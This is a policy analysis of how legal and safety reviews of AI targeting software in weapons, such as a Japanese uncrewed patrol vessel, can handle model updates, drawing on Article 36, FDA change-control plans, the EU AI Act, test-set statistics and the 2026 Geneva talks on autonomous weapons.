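The directive and the January strategy also conflict on ethics. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and its earlier responsible AI strategy, while the January strategy doesn't mention ethical use. The pending update may show which document prevails.

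In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same counter-drone weapon and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, lawyers should also finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

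A rule that requires a new review only when someone identifies a new risk prevents pointless repeats, but it requires them to identify the risk before running the tests that might reveal it. Boeing's change to MCAS would probably not have triggered a review under such a rule, because the people who considered the change saw no new risk.

A version of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 also describes a larger change in use, to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If a navy applied the idea to the patrol vessel's attacks, the vessel would move from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised, even if the model stayed the same.

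### When a learning system becomes a new weapon

The legal review under Article 36 applies to a *new* weapon, and lawyers disagree about when a weapon that learns becomes new.

On a strict view, any change in how the system picks targets requires a new review. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews covers weapons that are modified after they have passed review. A lawyer who took this literally would review every retrained model. The strict view is most convincing for systems that keep learning in use. If ten patrol vessels each learned from their own encounters, they would soon carry ten different models, and nobody would have tested any of them.

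Other lawyers focus on whether a change alters the weapon's function or effects. A navy that fits a better sight to a gun hardly needs a new legal opinion, and an update that cuts the false-warship rate from 0.8% to 0.4% makes unlawful attacks less likely. If every update had to wait months for legal review, units would use the worse model in the meantime. This is a good argument against sending every update to the lawyers, but not against testing it, since nobody knows that an update is better until testers have measured it.

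Whether retraining reopens the legal approval depends on what the lawyers approved. They could approve limits on which ships a model may propose, where, and how often it may err, instead of approving a particular model. Retraining within those limits would leave the approval standing. In Japan, lawyers approve a concept before any model exists, so on paper no retraining could affect their decision. If they write the 1% limit and the definition of "civilian" into the approval, an update that breaks the limit reopens it.

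The American directive requires a legal review of plans to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, but it leaves open what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If Japan adopted this view, headquarters software that proposes targets would need review even without missile batteries attached, and its updates might too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

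Reviewers can avoid much of the dispute by not allowing the patrol vessel's model to learn on board. The vessel can record pictures at sea, and developers can retrain the model ashore and release numbered versions, so lawyers and testers always have a fixed version to examine.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical software face the same problem. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI two years later.

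The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. An update that follows the plan needs no new application, but the plan does not cover updates that miss its criteria or go beyond the device's intended use.

A plan for the patrol vessel could allow developers to retrain the model on vessel types already on its list. It would not cover new kinds of target or new sensors. It would require new test images for each update, set the maximum number of errors allowed, and name the person who can order a return to the old version.

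Under a related rule in the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and a new one after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

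The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Defense ministries can therefore learn from the wording of the rule, but have little experience to draw on of how assessors will interpret it.

Some of this would work well for weapons. Setting the pass marks before retraining takes little effort and stops a project office from adjusting them to fit a disappointing update. The European rule on who takes over the duties would also help when a unit or a maintenance company retrains a model someone else built.

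Other parts of the FDA's approach depend on civilian conditions. A hospital often learns later whether a patient had the disease, but a crew that lets a ship pass may never find out what it was, so there are few reliable results for checking an update. Unlike a disease, an enemy may also study the new software. And the FDA doesn't build the devices it approves, while Japan's defense ministry would be approving a plan for equipment it wants to use. A military plan should therefore expire after a fixed time, or earlier if a new opponent or tactic appears.

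### Five updates and one test

A plan approved in advance makes updates easier, and every update is another chance for a bad model to get through. The patrol vessel's test allows no errors in 299 cases per condition. Suppose an update has a false-warship rate just above 1% in bad weather and almost no errors elsewhere. It passes with a probability of 0.99^299, or about 5%. If developers submit five such updates over the years, and testers use fresh pictures each time, the chance that at least one passes is:

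1 − (1 − 0.0495)^5 ≈ 22%

This assumes that every update is bad. Competent developers should do better, but testers can't see a model's true rate, so they have to plan for a bad update.

One remedy is to test each update at 99% confidence, which requires 459 cases without an error in each condition. The chance that at least one of five bad updates passes is then just under 5%. However, good models would also fail more often. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass all four conditions about 16% of the time instead of 30%. Allowing a few errors in a larger test would help, or developers could combine their improvements into fewer updates.

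The supply of new pictures limits how often the review can be repeated. Testing five updates, with 299 cases in each of four conditions, requires pictures of 5,980 civilian vessels. One patrol vessel that meets 50 a month would take about ten years to record them, and a fleet of ten would take about a year. The project office will be tempted to reuse the same 1,196 pictures for each update.

That does harm because developers learn from the results. If they didn't, similar models would tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that a bad one got through would not rise above 22%. A model with an error rate of 1% makes about three errors in 299 pictures. If the developers see which three and retrain until the model gets them right, the update will probably pass, although it may still be wrong on about 1% of ships outside the set.

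They can also do this without retraining on the test pictures. If they know the set, they can train 50 candidate models and submit one that makes no errors on it. Even if all 50 have a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one makes no errors on the set is 92%, if their errors are independent. Candidates trained on the same data share many errors, so the real chance would be lower, but probably still well above 5%.

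Reusing a test set also keeps a fault hidden once a test has missed it. If the set has no pictures of squid boats with their lamps lit, a model that confuses them with warships will pass, and so will every later version with the same fault. If each test used new pictures, the next one would have a good chance of finding it.

If the Maritime Self-Defense Force holds the test pictures, it could tell developers only whether the update passed, and retire each set after one use. Retired sets are still useful for training. Engineers can also use them to find what the retraining broke, by looking for ships that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

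### The Geneva decision and Requirement A-2

Requirement A-2, the rule on human involvement, could change even if the vessel stays the same, because the ministry has left it open to revision in light of the international talks.

Those talks reached a decision point in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva. Government experts had prepared a report with "elements for an instrument", which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to turn into a treaty within a year. Nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could block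 an agreement.

On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners complained that the mandate was watered down.

For Japanese reviewers, the date of a new text on autonomous weapons matters more than its wording. Research on the ministry's uncrewed surface vessel runs until fiscal 2030, so the text could arrive during the project. Its content is hard to predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and limit their targets to military objectives, Mother Jones reported. Such rules would probably not affect a patrol vessel whose operator approves every attack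 on a warship, but they could make a ground robot that selected human targets unlawful.

For each system they approve, reviewers can record which version of A-2 they applied and which features they based the decision on, such as operator approval or a time limit. If the policy changes in 2028, the ministry can then search these records for systems whose approval relied on the old wording instead of reviewing every system again.
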